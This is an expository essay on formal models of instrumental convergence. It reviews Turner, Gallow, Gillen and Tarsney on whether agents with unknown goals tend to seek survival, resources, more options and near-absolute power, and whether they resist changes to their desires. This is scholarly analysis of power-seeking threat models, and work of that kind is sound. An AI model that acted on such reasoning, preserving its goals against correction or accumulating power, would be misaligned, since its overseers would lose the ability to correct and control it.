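In the five-square grid, the reward for a square is a times its first coordinate plus b times its second. With a = 3 and b = 1, going right leads to a reward of up to 7 and going up leads to 1. If we swap the weights, the rewards are 5 and 3, so right is still better. With a = −1 and b = 1, going up is better, but swapping those weights makes going right better. Swapping the weights of any goal that favours going up gives one that favours going right, so in each pair of swapped goals, at least as many favour right as up.

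The last grid has two squares on each side, and swapping each square with its counterpart turns one side into the other. If every square has its own reward, neither side can be best for more permutations of a goal than the other. But suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a square's coordinates. If the weights are 1 and 2, going right is best whichever coordinate gets which weight, since it leads to a reward of 3 and everything on the left is negative. If the weights are −1 and −2, going left is best both ways. Right is therefore best for every permutation of the first goal and left for every permutation of the second, so no result holds for most goals.

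The symmetry of the squares doesn't help here because swapping the sides changes the sign of both coordinates. Permuting the features can only exchange the two coordinates, which never turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1).

The shapes behave differently. Swapping the triangle's square with the star's and then reading off the features gives the same result as reading off the features first and then exchanging "triangle" and "star". Turner shows that when the order doesn't matter in this way, a symmetry among states is also a symmetry among features.

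He applies similar reasoning to the strategy game StarCraft II, in which players mine resources and fight. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end. If any weight is positive, he expects a trained agent to gather as much of that resource as it can, which requires staying in the game. If every weight is negative, he expects it to throw its resources away, after which losing no longer matters. This is an informal argument, not an experiment. It also makes resources part of the final goal, so survival is the useful means.

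The counting argument does not require optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli replace the goal with any setting that affects a decision. They call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single permutation turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. At least as many settings must then favour the second set as the first. If n permutations do this, and the new settings are all allowed and all different, at least n times as many settings favour the second set. For example, a dial with six positions that kills Pac-Man only at position 1 is retargetable away from death, but a procedure that always chooses death is not. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better algorithms tend to be more retargetable because they can find more of the available outcomes. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, the learning algorithm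 DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards for items can send it elsewhere.

### When every history is a separate outcome

Turner and Tadepalli also describe a position in *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the agent has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If goals are rankings of the actions themselves, climbing down is best for only one goal in five, so the agent usually dies. If goals are rankings of later outcomes, climbing down is best for most goals, because a living agent can reach more outcomes.

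Turner had already shown in 2021 how much depends on what a goal ranks, using an agent that looks at a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it starts by flipping pixel 1, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on the image. Suppose the image has four pixels and the agent acts three times. The count then depends on what its goal can take into account:

| What the goal can depend on | Outcomes after flipping pixel 1 first | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 first | Share of goals for which dying is best |
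|---|---|---|---|
| The final image, and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 7 | 1 in 9 |
| All the images, in order | 1 | 16 | 1 in 49 |
| All the images and all the actions | 16 | 16 | 1 in 4 |

The first row has nine outcomes, one for death and eight for the images a living agent can finish with. An agent that flips pixel 2 first can reach seven of these eight images. In the second row, each of the three safe first actions leads to 4 × 4 = 16 sequences of images, while a dead agent sees the same image at every step. The difference between the rows grows with time. If the agent acts 50 times and survives, there are still only eight images it can finish with, but each safe first action leads to about 3 × 10²⁹ sequences.

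In the last row, the actions of a dead agent count as part of the outcome. It can still try to flip any of the four pixels at each of the two remaining steps, so it has 16 ways to continue, though all of them look the same on the screen. Every first action now leads to a subtree of the same size, so we can pair the histories that follow one action with those that follow another. Swapping the values of paired histories turns each goal that favours the first action into one that favours the second, and vice versa, so equally many goals favour each. Turner concludes that if we picked one of these goals at random, the optimal behaviour would look like random twitching.

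The student's blog creates the same kind of tree. Turner accepts that for most goals over the enlarged states, no particular action has an advantage. But the original goals didn't depend on the blog, and counting only goals that ignore it gives the original count. Adding the blog introduces an enormous number of goals that depend on its contents, and these outnumber the rest. Survival remains just as useful to someone who doesn't care about those contents.

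An ordinary record of events wouldn't even out the count, because a robot can't influence a security camera's footage after it has been destroyed. The blog would have to keep recording the choices of an agent that can't do anything. In some worlds, the state itself contains such a record. If different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, anyone who knew the full state could work out everything the agent had done. Turner notes that this is roughly true when the dynamics are reversible and the agent can observe everything. In such a world, a complete enough description can remove the majority without a blog.

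The same thing can happen with money. Ines can move her hands in as many ways with £1,000 as with nothing. If we count every sequence of movements as a separate outcome, the money doesn't give her more outcomes, although it changes what happens when she holds out her hand to a shopkeeper. It gives her more options only if we count all the ways of standing outside the shop with an empty purse as one outcome, and buying a cello, a new roof or a passage to Lisbon as three separate outcomes.

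## Gallow's agent with random desires: why more choices need not mean more resources

If every way of standing outside the shop counts as a separate outcome, Ines can reach as many outcomes with an empty purse as with a full one. Gallow thinks a model of real decisions should allow for distinctions this fine, because an agent may care about what it does on the way to an outcome. For instance, a machine that most wants to calculate digits of π might not want to pause, even to gather atoms that would let it calculate faster.

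Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He fixes a decision with n available acts, draws Sia's desires at random, and asks whether any act has a better than 1/n chance of being the rational one. He counts such an act as a convergent means, but only in a weak sense. With ten acts, one with an 11% chance qualifies, although Sia will probably do something else.

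Gallow assigns probabilities to Sia's desires. He doesn't assign them to the decisions she might face, because he knows of no natural way to do so. Some of his results hold in every decision, but the rest depend on which decision Sia faces, and therefore on her environment.

### Desires as numbers

Gallow uses "world" to mean a complete way for things to go, from the beginning of time to the end. The desire function D gives each world W a number D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies Sia's desires. As in a decision tree, the expected utility of an act A is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Here the outcomes are worlds, the utility of W is D(W), and P_A(W) is the probability of W if Sia does A.

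**Proposition 1.** If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desire functions make the first more rational than the second, and infinitely many others make the second more rational.

Suppose Sia can sail to Dublin or fly. She has a 60% chance of arriving wet if she sails and a 10% chance if she flies. Let every world in which she arrives wet have the value x, and every other world the value y. Sailing is then worth 0.6x + 0.4y and flying 0.1x + 0.9y, a difference of 0.5(x − y). Sailing is better whenever x is greater than y, flying is better whenever y is greater than x, and infinitely many pairs of values meet each condition.

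Gallow's milk errand is an example of a desire that can make gathering resources irrational. Suppose the walk to the shop and back takes 20 minutes, and going to the bank for extra money adds another 15. If D(W) falls with every minute the milk takes to arrive, Sia should skip the bank. Now suppose there is a bicycle in the shed, which takes two minutes to unlock and cuts the trip to eight. The bicycle is also a resource, and Sia should fetch it. Her desire is the same in both cases, but the bicycle saves more time than it takes to get and the money doesn't.

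Proposition 1 doesn't refute instrumental convergence, as Gallow points out, because the thesis is only about what agents are likely to do.

He also distinguishes two kinds of decision. In a small-world decision, some world could result from more than one act. This can't happen in a grand-world decision, because each world includes which act Sia chose. Suppose she can choose any of three holidays or let a die choose for her. If she cares only about which holiday she gets, the die is never better than choosing her favourite. In the grand-world version, she might prefer the die because she enjoys the surprise. Gallow's Proposition 2 is that in any grand-world decision, every act is the single best one for infinitely many desire functions.

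### Drawing the desires at random

Gallow's probability distribution over desire functions meets three main conditions:

1. The expected value of D(W) is the same number, μ, for every world.
2. For each world, D(W) is as likely to be at least μ + x as it is to be at most μ − x.
3. Learning how much Sia values some worlds tells us nothing about how much she values others.

It follows from these assumptions that, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second (his Proposition 3). The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of the values of worlds. The weights add up to zero, so μ cancels out. This leaves a sum of independent terms, each symmetrically distributed around zero, so the sum is as likely to be positive as negative.

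So if Sia's only decision is between a full barrel of oil and an empty one, she has a 50% chance of preferring each. This is a rather odd test of whether oil is useful, since Sia never gets to decide what to do with it. Gallow deals with later decisions separately.

### Acts that leave less to chance

Two acts can each be preferred half the time and still have different chances of being the best of three. To show this, Gallow adds the assumption that the values of all worlds follow the same normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). Proposition 4 then states that, in a grand-world decision, an act is more likely to be the best one the larger its magnitude is:

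‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The magnitude is 1 if the act leads to a single world for certain, and smaller if its probability is spread over more worlds. For example:

| Act | Worlds it could lead to | Magnitude | Chance of being the best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a fixed prize | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| Toss a coin for one of two other prizes | 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| Draw one of four cards, each with another prize | 4 | 0.5 | 29% |

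These match the percentages in Gallow's illustration. The expected utility of drawing a card is an average of four independent values, so it tends to be close to μ. The fixed prize has a single value, which is more often very high but also more often very low, so taking it is the act most likely to be the worst.

The effect is limited because every act in a grand-world decision with n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen (Gallow's Proposition 5). With three acts, that minimum is 25%.

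Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. Improving one's own mind may well leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she is cleverer. Whether acquiring resources leaves more or less to chance depends on the environment. Buying a barrel of oil at a fixed price is predictable, but drilling for one isn't. A resource can also make later events more predictable, as when a spare tyre makes a driver more certain to arrive.

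### Keeping desires and keeping choices

The second bias Gallow identifies is towards desire preservation. Suppose Sia will soon choose between a and b, but can first change her desires in a way that will make her choose a. If she cares only about which of the two she gets, changing her desires never helps. If she now prefers a, she will choose it anyway, and if she prefers b, the change would make her choose a instead.

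The bias remains if she also cares about whether her desires change. She then compares one world, in which they change and she gets a, with the better of two worlds in which they don't change. If the values of the three worlds are independent and come from the same distribution, the probability that the best world is one of those two is 2/3.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because abandoning a goal isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. This objection applies less to Gallow's comparison, because he asks only which act Sia's present desires favour, and allows that they sometimes favour change.

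The third bias, towards acts that allow more choices later, has the same source. Suppose Sia can take a job in Oslo today, or wait until tomorrow and choose between Lima and Cairo. She is as likely to prefer Oslo to Lima as the reverse, and likewise for Oslo and Cairo. Each of the three cities is equally likely to be her favourite, and she can choose two of them only by waiting, so waiting is best with probability 2/3.

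Gallow's version offers Sia a new prize each day and ends when Sia takes one. With five prizes, waiting on the first day is best 80% of the time. Gallow explains this differently for the two views of sequential choice. A resolute Sia picks among five complete plans, four of which begin by waiting. A Sia who reasons backwards compares the first prize with the best of the other four.

### A barrel with no buyers

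Suppose that instead of waiting, Sia fetches a barrel of oil. If she lives in a port, she can sell the oil and buy a ticket to Lima or Cairo, so fetching it is best with probability 2/3, just as waiting was. But on an island with no buyers, engines or lamps, she can only stay there with the oil. There is one outcome with the oil and one without it, so the probability that fetching it is best falls to 1/2. The oil and the distribution of her desires are the same in both places, but on the island the oil gives her no new choices.

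More generally, suppose Sia can choose among m outcomes without a resource and k outcomes with it. If all the outcomes differ and their values are independent and identically distributed, acquiring the resource is best with probability k/(m + k):

| Outcomes without the resource | Outcomes with the resource | Chance that acquiring it is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
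| 10 | 11 | 52% |
| 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 10 | 5 | 33% |

In the third row, Sia can do ten things with or without the barrel. Because this is a grand-world decision, she may like or dislike having a barrel while she does them. If she doesn't care about the barrel itself, she is indifferent between fetching it and leaving it. In the last row, fetching it rules out half of the things she could have done, perhaps because it takes all afternoon.

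An agent can also gain choices without gaining resources or safety. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With only one round, Proposition 3 implies that each option is equally likely to be best. With a possible second round, playing is best 64% of the time if the values of all the possible endings are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Further rounds raise this figure because they add plans that begin by playing. The calculation gives no special weight to staying alive, since Sia's desires are as likely to favour an early death as a long life.

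Gallow also doubts that removing other people would leave Sia with more choices, since people tend to force decisions on her.

Even where a bias favours resources, it may be very small. Gallow remarks that someone choosing a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but is very unlikely to choose either.

### A world of a thousand numbers

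Before publication, Gallow posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on the forum LessWrong. Jeremy Gillen objected that none of its models included actions like acquiring resources or improving technology. He argued that the model of one-off choices was irrelevant to instrumental convergence, which is about putting yourself in a better position for later.

Gillen proposed a richer environment. Its state is a list of 1,000 numbers, and the agent acts a million times. Ordinary actions make small changes to the list. Other actions increase the agent's intelligence, technology or resources. Technology makes later actions more powerful, intelligence helps the agent predict their effects, and the agent can spend resources to get more control over the state. The utility function is a random function of the whole history. He expected most agents to build up their power early and use it later.

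Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what would happen in this environment. He saw two opposing biases. An early action that leads to more choices is favoured because more plans begin with it. But those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He was sure only that, given any two complete plans, Sia would be equally likely to prefer either.

Gillen answered that the test should be which action the best plan starts with, not which of two complete plans is preferred. One plan might make a million small changes, and another might improve technology once and then make 999,999 larger ones. Each could be preferred to the other half the time, even though nearly all of the best plans start by improving technology.

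This seems right, and it doesn't contradict Proposition 3. In the example with five prizes, the plan of taking the first prize is as likely to beat any other single plan as to lose to it, but the best plan begins by waiting in four fifths of cases. Gallow uses this fact in his discussion of sequential decisions. But in the thread he cited Proposition 3 to argue that self-preservation plans were no more likely to be rational than other plans, and Gillen's objection applies to that argument.

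Gillen then made the environment predictable and kept the number of available actions the same, to remove both biases Gallow described. An ordinary action raises or lowers one of the numbers by 0.01, and improved technology increases the step to 0.1. Gallow did not reply to this second version in the thread.

### What the random desires contribute

A much smaller model shows where Gillen's expected result would come from. The agent acts ten times on a number that starts at 0. Each action can move the number up or down by 1, but the agent can use the first action to improve its tool instead. Only the first action can improve the tool. If the agent uses it that way, the other nine actions each move the number by 10 instead of 1.

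If the values of complete histories are independent and identically distributed, improving the tool is best for exactly a third of the possible sets of desires. Each first action leaves nine steps with two possible moves each, so 2⁹ = 512 histories follow it. The better tool moves the number ten times as far, but it doesn't give the agent more histories to choose from. The same argument applies to Gillen's second version if each first action leaves the same number of histories.

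Other kinds of desires give different results:

| What the agent wants | Improving the tool is best | Keeping the old tool is best | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final number with the highest value, with independent random values | 42% | 47% | 11% |
| To move the number as far as possible, up or down as its goal dictates | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| To finish as close as possible to a random target between −100 and 100 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
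| To finish as close as possible to a random target between −10 and 10 | 0% | 90% | 10% |

In the first row, the old tool has a slight advantage because it can reach eleven final numbers and the better tool only ten. The better tool's numbers are further apart, but this doesn't matter if the value of 90 is unrelated to the value of 80. In the next two rows, nearby numbers have similar values, and many goals require going a long way. Nearby numbers also have similar values in the last row, but the targets are all within the old tool's range, and the better tool is too coarse to hit most of them.

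Gillen suggested drawing the utility function from a Gaussian process, a way of generating random functions that can give nearby points similar values. Several other readers of Gallow's draft also thought it was unrealistic to assign values to similar worlds independently. A world in which Sia's cup is an inch further to the left, for example, will probably satisfy her about as well as this one. Gillen acknowledged that his result depended "a little" on the distribution of desires, but in the small model it depends on that distribution a great deal.

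Even if agents value similar worlds similarly, technology may not be useful for many goals. Suppose each of 1,000 agents wants to move a different one of the 1,000 numbers as far as possible. Technology that strengthens changes to any number helps all of them, while technology that strengthens changes only to the seventeenth number helps just one, even though the agents' goals are the same in both environments. Gillen's model assumes that technology strengthens whatever the agent does and that resources give it control over the state. He says he based these assumptions on the real world. They may describe electricity or computing power well, but they are assumptions about the environment and don't follow from agents having random desires.

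When one reader doubted that his models correspond to reality, Gallow replied that the objection should be to his probability distribution over Sia's desires, and asked which distribution he should use instead. He had chosen the most natural one he could think of to be charitable to the thesis of instrumental convergence, which he read in light of the idea that an intelligent agent could want anything. One commenter thought the only non-arbitrary choice was the distribution of goals that actual training produces. That distribution would be a better basis for predicting what particular AI systems will do, but the predictions would no longer be made in ignorance of their goals.

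### How later writers use the result

Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false. *The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasises that he finds biases and not guarantees. It still cites one of these, a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, as support for the idea that agents typically try to keep their options open. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite him to support their view that the exact force of arguments from instrumental convergence is still being investigated.

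In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney describes Gallow's case as mainly negative, since Gallow finds a lack of support for convergent power-seeking and doesn't claim to argue comprehensively against it. Tarsney doesn't assume that his own random agents have independent desires, because ignorance about an agent's goals doesn't clearly justify that assumption. But he notes that if utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, we can calculate the probability of any choice, as in the example with Oslo, Lima and Cairo.

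Thorstad thinks Gallow has shown that we can't predict harmful power-seeking without more substantive assumptions about what agents are like and what motivates them. To predict whether agents will seek resources, we also need assumptions about their environment. Even if we knew all of Sia's desires, we couldn't tell whether to expect her to fetch the barrel without knowing whether anyone on the island would buy it.

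## Decision trees ranked by what they make possible

Gallow can calculate Sia's chance of fetching the barrel because he assumes that her desires about different worlds are independent. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney assumes less about an agent's goals. He ranks situations by what an agent could bring about there and asks which rankings predict the agent's choices when its goals are unknown. One of these rankings formalizes the idea that a resource is good for every purpose. Tarsney (2025) listed the paper as under review in his August curriculum vitae.

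### Lotteries and random agents

A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Suppose a damaged ship will end up in one of three harbours: Ardal, Brekke or Dale. The captain can steer for any of them, but because the current is strong, she has a 50% chance of reaching the one she chooses and a 25% chance of ending up in each of the others. With the harbours in alphabetical order, steering for Ardal is the lottery (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and steering for Brekke is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25).

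She could also toss a coin to decide between Ardal and Brekke, which gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). Tarsney allows any such mixture. With three outcomes, we can draw every possible lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty of one harbour. The lotteries open to the captain form a smaller triangle in the middle.

Tarsney's random agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

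1. **Symmetry.** Swapping the utilities of different outcomes makes no difference to the probability.
2. **Regularity.** The distribution doesn't rule out any range of utility functions, however narrow. For example, there is some chance that the captain values Ardal between 0.70 and 0.71, Brekke between 0.20 and 0.21, and Dale between 0.90 and 0.91.
3. **Non-uniformity.** The probability that the agent values every outcome equally is zero, since such an agent would in effect have no goals.

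Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses at random between options it values equally. The agent is also certain that its utilities will stay the same and that it will keep maximising expected utility.

Many distributions meet these conditions, including some in which most agents like nearly everything and others in which most agents like almost nothing. Tarsney's positive results have to hold for all of these distributions.

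He then defines three degrees of convergence for a ranking of subtrees. In each case, the agent chooses between two actions, one of which leads to a higher-ranked subtree:

- The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked subtree as the other.
- It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked subtree.
- It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher-ranked subtree with probability 1.

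### Inclusion and interiority

Suppose the captain can take on a pilot book for Ardal, which describes the reefs and currents near that harbour. If she steers for Ardal with the book, she has an 80% chance of getting there and a 10% chance of ending up in each of the other two harbours. The book makes no difference if she steers elsewhere. With the book, she can still choose any lottery she could choose without it, and she can also choose this new one. Tarsney calls this relation inclusion, because the larger set of lotteries includes the smaller one.

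**Proposition 1.** Inclusion is weakly convergent. If the larger set also contains something extra, the relation is strictly convergent but not absolutely convergent.

The weak part holds because the agent's best lottery in the smaller set is also in the larger one. For the strict part, take any lottery found only in the larger set. The smaller set contains all mixtures of its members, so it has no dents or gaps, and we can draw a straight line (or, with more outcomes, a flat surface) between it and the extra lottery. Some utility function increases across that line, so it gives the extra lottery a higher expected utility than anything in the smaller set. The same is true of slightly different utility functions, and by regularity these functions together have positive probability. So some agents prefer the larger set, none prefers the smaller one, and the rest choose at random.

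If the captain's three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, she wants the book 42% of the time. In most of these cases Ardal is her favourite harbour, and in the others it is a close second. She is indifferent the other 58% of the time, so if she breaks ties at random, she takes the book 71% of the time.

Now suppose she can take on fuel instead, which gives her an 80% chance of reaching whichever harbour she steers for and a 10% chance of ending up in each of the others. She can now take any lottery she had before, shift a little probability from any harbour to any other, and still have a lottery within her reach. Tarsney calls this interiority, because her old set of lotteries lies in the interior of the larger new one.

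**Proposition 2.** Interiority is absolutely convergent.

This is because an agent can take its best lottery in the smaller set and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The new lottery is better, and it is still in the larger set because that set has room on all sides of the smaller one. This works for any agent that doesn't value all outcomes equally. So every captain who prefers some harbours to others wants the fuel, but many have no use for the book.

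The difference matters more when getting the resource is risky. Suppose the current might sweep the ship into Dale on the way to the fuel barge. A captain who values Ardal at 1 and the other harbours at 0 expects 0.5 without the fuel and 0.8 with it, so she accepts any risk below 37.5%. If she also values Brekke at 0.9, she has less to gain and accepts only risks below about 18.5%. Every captain with a preference among the harbours accepts any risk below one in six. There is no such minimum for the pilot book, because a captain who values only Brekke has a 50% chance of getting there with or without it and wouldn't run any risk for it.

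So with interiority, the weak claim partly supports the pursuit claim. If a resource enlarges what an agent can do in this way, the agent has a reason to get it even if that means giving something up, as long as the loss is small enough.

### What an all-purpose resource has to do

Tarsney suggests that an agent might gain power in the sense of interiority by getting more of an all-purpose resource such as money, energy or computing power, since this could raise its chance of success whatever its goal. The fuel in the example does this. However, he warns that the assumption behind this argument is quite idealised, and that the case for resources is weaker than the cases for survival and information.

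The argument for survival is that a dead agent has only one lottery left. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, then staying alive keeps that lottery and adds others. Likewise, an agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have without it. In both cases, the agent keeps its original options, and this requires little more than the ability to do nothing or to ignore what it learns. Nothing this general guarantees that a resource will help with every goal, such as a full tank of fuel helping a ship enter every harbour.

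The table shows what happens if the harbours are different. The captain's utilities are again independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the fuel itself is free.

| Chance of reaching the harbour she steers for, with fuel | Wants the fuel | Is indifferent | Refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all three | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% for Ardal, still 50% for the others | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| 80% for Ardal and Brekke, but only 40% for Dale | 76% | 0% | 24% |

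In the second row, the fuel is no better than the pilot book. Perhaps the water near Brekke and Dale is too rough for an engine to make a difference. Interiority requires the resource to help in every direction, so it fails for money if a single market is missing, even if the other 99 of 100 goals are unaffected.

In the third row, the fuel makes the ship too heavy for the shallow entrance to Dale, and the captain can't throw it overboard, so taking the fuel rules out Dale. Most captains still want it, but some whose favourite is Dale do not. Tarsney thinks that most, if not all, real choices involve tradeoffs like this, so real agents will rarely if ever face options that can be ranked by inclusion or interiority. As with Good's theorem, he still thinks the idealisation could be useful.

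Interiority also fails if the agent could already be certain about something. A lottery in the interior must give every outcome some probability, because a probability can't go below zero. Suppose Ines can use salt to buy a cello, a new roof or a passage to Lisbon from the depot, but is certain to get none of them without it. No set of lotteries can contain this certainty in its interior, so the salt gives her only inclusion. It doesn't help someone who would most like Ines to have none of the three, since that would happen without the salt.

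For the same reason, interiority never holds in an environment without chance, such as the building with one-way doors. Every plan there has a guaranteed result, so a resource can only add new results, not make existing ones more likely.

Interiority requires some unpredictability because it covers goals the agent might already be able to achieve, as well as goals out of its reach. A resource can help with goals the agent can already achieve only if success is uncertain and the resource can reduce that uncertainty. Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips is in this position.

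Unlike inclusion, interiority can still hold when conditions are slightly less than ideal. If the trip to the barge has a 10% chance of ending in Dale, the captain's new lotteries all shift slightly towards Dale, but her old lotteries still have room on every side. If the chance is one in six, there is no room left on one side. So assuming that the captain gives up nothing to get a resource is fairly harmless if she gives up little and the resource adds a lot. The assumption that the resource helps in every direction is more demanding. If fuel is useless near Dale, making it easier to get doesn't help a captain who cares only about reaching Dale.

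### Swapping the outcomes

Inclusion and interiority compare situations only when everything the agent could do in one is also possible in the other. They can't compare Oslo today with a choice between Lima and Cairo tomorrow, since waiting rules out Oslo. Tarsney deals with such cases by relabelling outcomes. In this broader sense, one situation gives at least as much power as another if some permutation of the outcomes turns every lottery in the second into a lottery in the first. This is similar to how Turner and colleagues use copies of visit distributions, but it applies to sets of lotteries.

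This gives four relations:

| Relation | What the larger set contains | Convergence of the strict relation |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The smaller set and something more | Strict |
| Interiority | The smaller set, with room on all sides | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the smaller set and something more | None of the three degrees beyond weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of the smaller set, with room on all sides | Strict |

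**Proposition 3.** Permuted inclusion is weakly convergent. Even if the larger set contains something extra, the relation is neither strictly nor absolutely convergent.

By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its relabelled copy as the reverse. Adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse, so the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. But the addition may not attract anyone new. In Tarsney's example, there are three outcomes, and the agent can go up or down:

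| Choice | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery for going up into the first lottery for going down. Going down also offers a second lottery, so by permuted inclusion it gives more power. But the third outcome has the same probability in every lottery, so the choice depends only on which of the other two the agent prefers. An agent that prefers the first outcome goes up and one that prefers the second goes down, and each is equally likely.

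The second lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway. They all choose it, because it makes the second outcome even more likely, but it gives no other agent a reason to go down. The same can happen with resources. A voucher for a bigger meal at a fish restaurant is useful to people who were already going to eat there, but it doesn't attract people who hate fish.

**Proposition 4.** Permuted interiority is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

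The proof works by finding agents that the extra room does attract. Some utility functions favour the smaller set over its relabelled copy, and others favour the copy. If we gradually blend one kind of function into the other, at some point the agent values the two sets equally. The larger set has room around the copy, so it offers this agent something better than either. The same is true of agents that very slightly prefer the smaller set to the copy. These agents would choose the smaller set if the copy were the only alternative, and regularity gives them a positive probability.

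For example, suppose the northern channel leads to Ardal with probability 0.6, Brekke with 0.3 and Dale with 0.1, and the captain can't steer there. In the southern channel, she can choose among three lotteries over the same towns: (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.05, 0.4, 0.55) and (0.05, 0.2, 0.75). Swapping Ardal and Dale in the northern lottery gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), which is the average of the three southern ones. If that were the only southern lottery, exactly half of all captains would go south. Being able to steer raises this to 56% when utilities are independent and uniform. A captain who cares only about Ardal still goes north, because the south gives her at most a 20% chance of getting there.

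Tarsney notes that some weaker relations are also strictly convergent. His four relations don't settle the case of the fuel that is too heavy for Dale, but symmetry alone does. Only captains whose favourite harbour is Dale ever refuse the fuel, and each harbour is equally likely to be a captain's favourite. At least two thirds of captains therefore want the fuel under any distribution that meets Tarsney's conditions.

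### A pilot or a tug

Tarsney proves that, on his assumptions, we can't give every situation a power score that would let us predict which of any two situations a random agent is more likely to choose.

**Proposition 5.** A ranking that compares every pair of decision trees cannot be both weakly convergent overall and strictly convergent whenever it puts one tree above another.

Suppose the ship has lost its engine and will drift into each of the three harbours with equal probability. The captain can hire a pilot or a tug, but not both. The pilot can keep the ship out of any one harbour, leaving an equal chance of the other two, such as (1/2, 1/2, 0). The tug can make any one harbour more likely, for example by changing the probabilities to (3/5, 1/5, 1/5).

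| How the captain values the harbours | Best expected utility with the pilot | Best expected utility with the tug |
|---|---|---|
| Two at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| One at 1 and two at 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

A captain who is content with two of the harbours hires the pilot to avoid the bad one, while a captain content with only one hires the tug. If nearly all agents are of the first kind, a random agent will almost certainly choose the pilot, and if nearly all are of the second kind, the tug. Both distributions can meet Tarsney's three conditions. He gives the same construction for any number of outcomes n. The pilot leaves each remaining outcome with a chance of 1/(n − 1), and the tug raises one outcome to 3/(n + 2) and leaves each of the others at 1/(n + 2).

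The distributions don't have to be so extreme. Suppose a captain values her favourite harbour at 1, her least favourite at 0 and the other at b. The pilot gives her (1 + b)/2 and the tug gives her 3/5 + b/5, so the pilot is better if b is above 1/3. If the three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, she prefers the pilot 67% of the time. If each utility is instead the cube of such a number, high values are rarer, and she prefers the pilot only 43% of the time. So no single ranking of the pilot and the tug is right for both distributions. Even a tie would be wrong, because neither distribution divides captains evenly.

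Tarsney considers one natural way to score power: take every event (every set of outcomes), find the highest probability the agent could give it, and average the results. Three harbours give eight events, including the empty set and the set of all three. The pilot can give any single harbour a probability of up to 1/2 and any pair a probability of up to 1, for an average of about 0.69. The tug can give any single harbour up to 3/5 and any pair up to 4/5, for an average of 0.65. The pilot scores higher, but the score doesn't predict what a random agent will do. POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, gives every state a number, but only once someone has chosen a distribution of reward functions.

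Tarsney explains the problem by noting that different agents want different kinds of power. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid a few bad outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants to make a few excellent outcomes more likely. If an agent considers most outcomes about equally good, it will want influence over the few that are much better or worse. If it considers half of them good and half bad, it will want to end up in the good half and won't care much which good outcome it gets.

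This limits what we can infer from the fact that a resource has many uses. Compared with drifting, both the pilot and the tug satisfy interiority, so every captain with a preference among the harbours would rather hire either one than drift, and the weak claim is true of both. But if a captain can hire only one, we need to know something about her goals to predict which she will choose. The same may be true of choosing between insurance and investment, or between a bigger army and a better wall.

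### Near-absolute power

The problem largely disappears if one of the options gives the agent almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximiser can't do better than this, because it can pick its favourite outcome. Absolute power ranks highest by inclusion and permuted inclusion. It also ranks highest by interiority and permuted interiority, provided that the alternative doesn't let the agent make any particular set of outcomes certain.

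Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. Suppose repairing her engine gives the captain a 98% chance of reaching whichever harbour she chooses and a 1% chance of reaching each of the others. Every captain with a preference would rather have the engine than the tug. She would also prefer the engine to the pilot, unless she values her second choice at more than about 0.98 on a scale where her worst harbour is 0 and her best is 1.

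How much she would risk for the engine depends on what she already has. If she cares about only one harbour and has hired the pilot, her expected utility is 0.5. She would give up the pilot and accept nearly a 49% risk of reaching neither that harbour nor the barge for a chance to repair the engine. If she is content with either of two harbours, the pilot already gives her 1 and the engine only 0.99, so she wouldn't accept any risk. Tarsney makes the same exception, saying that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it.

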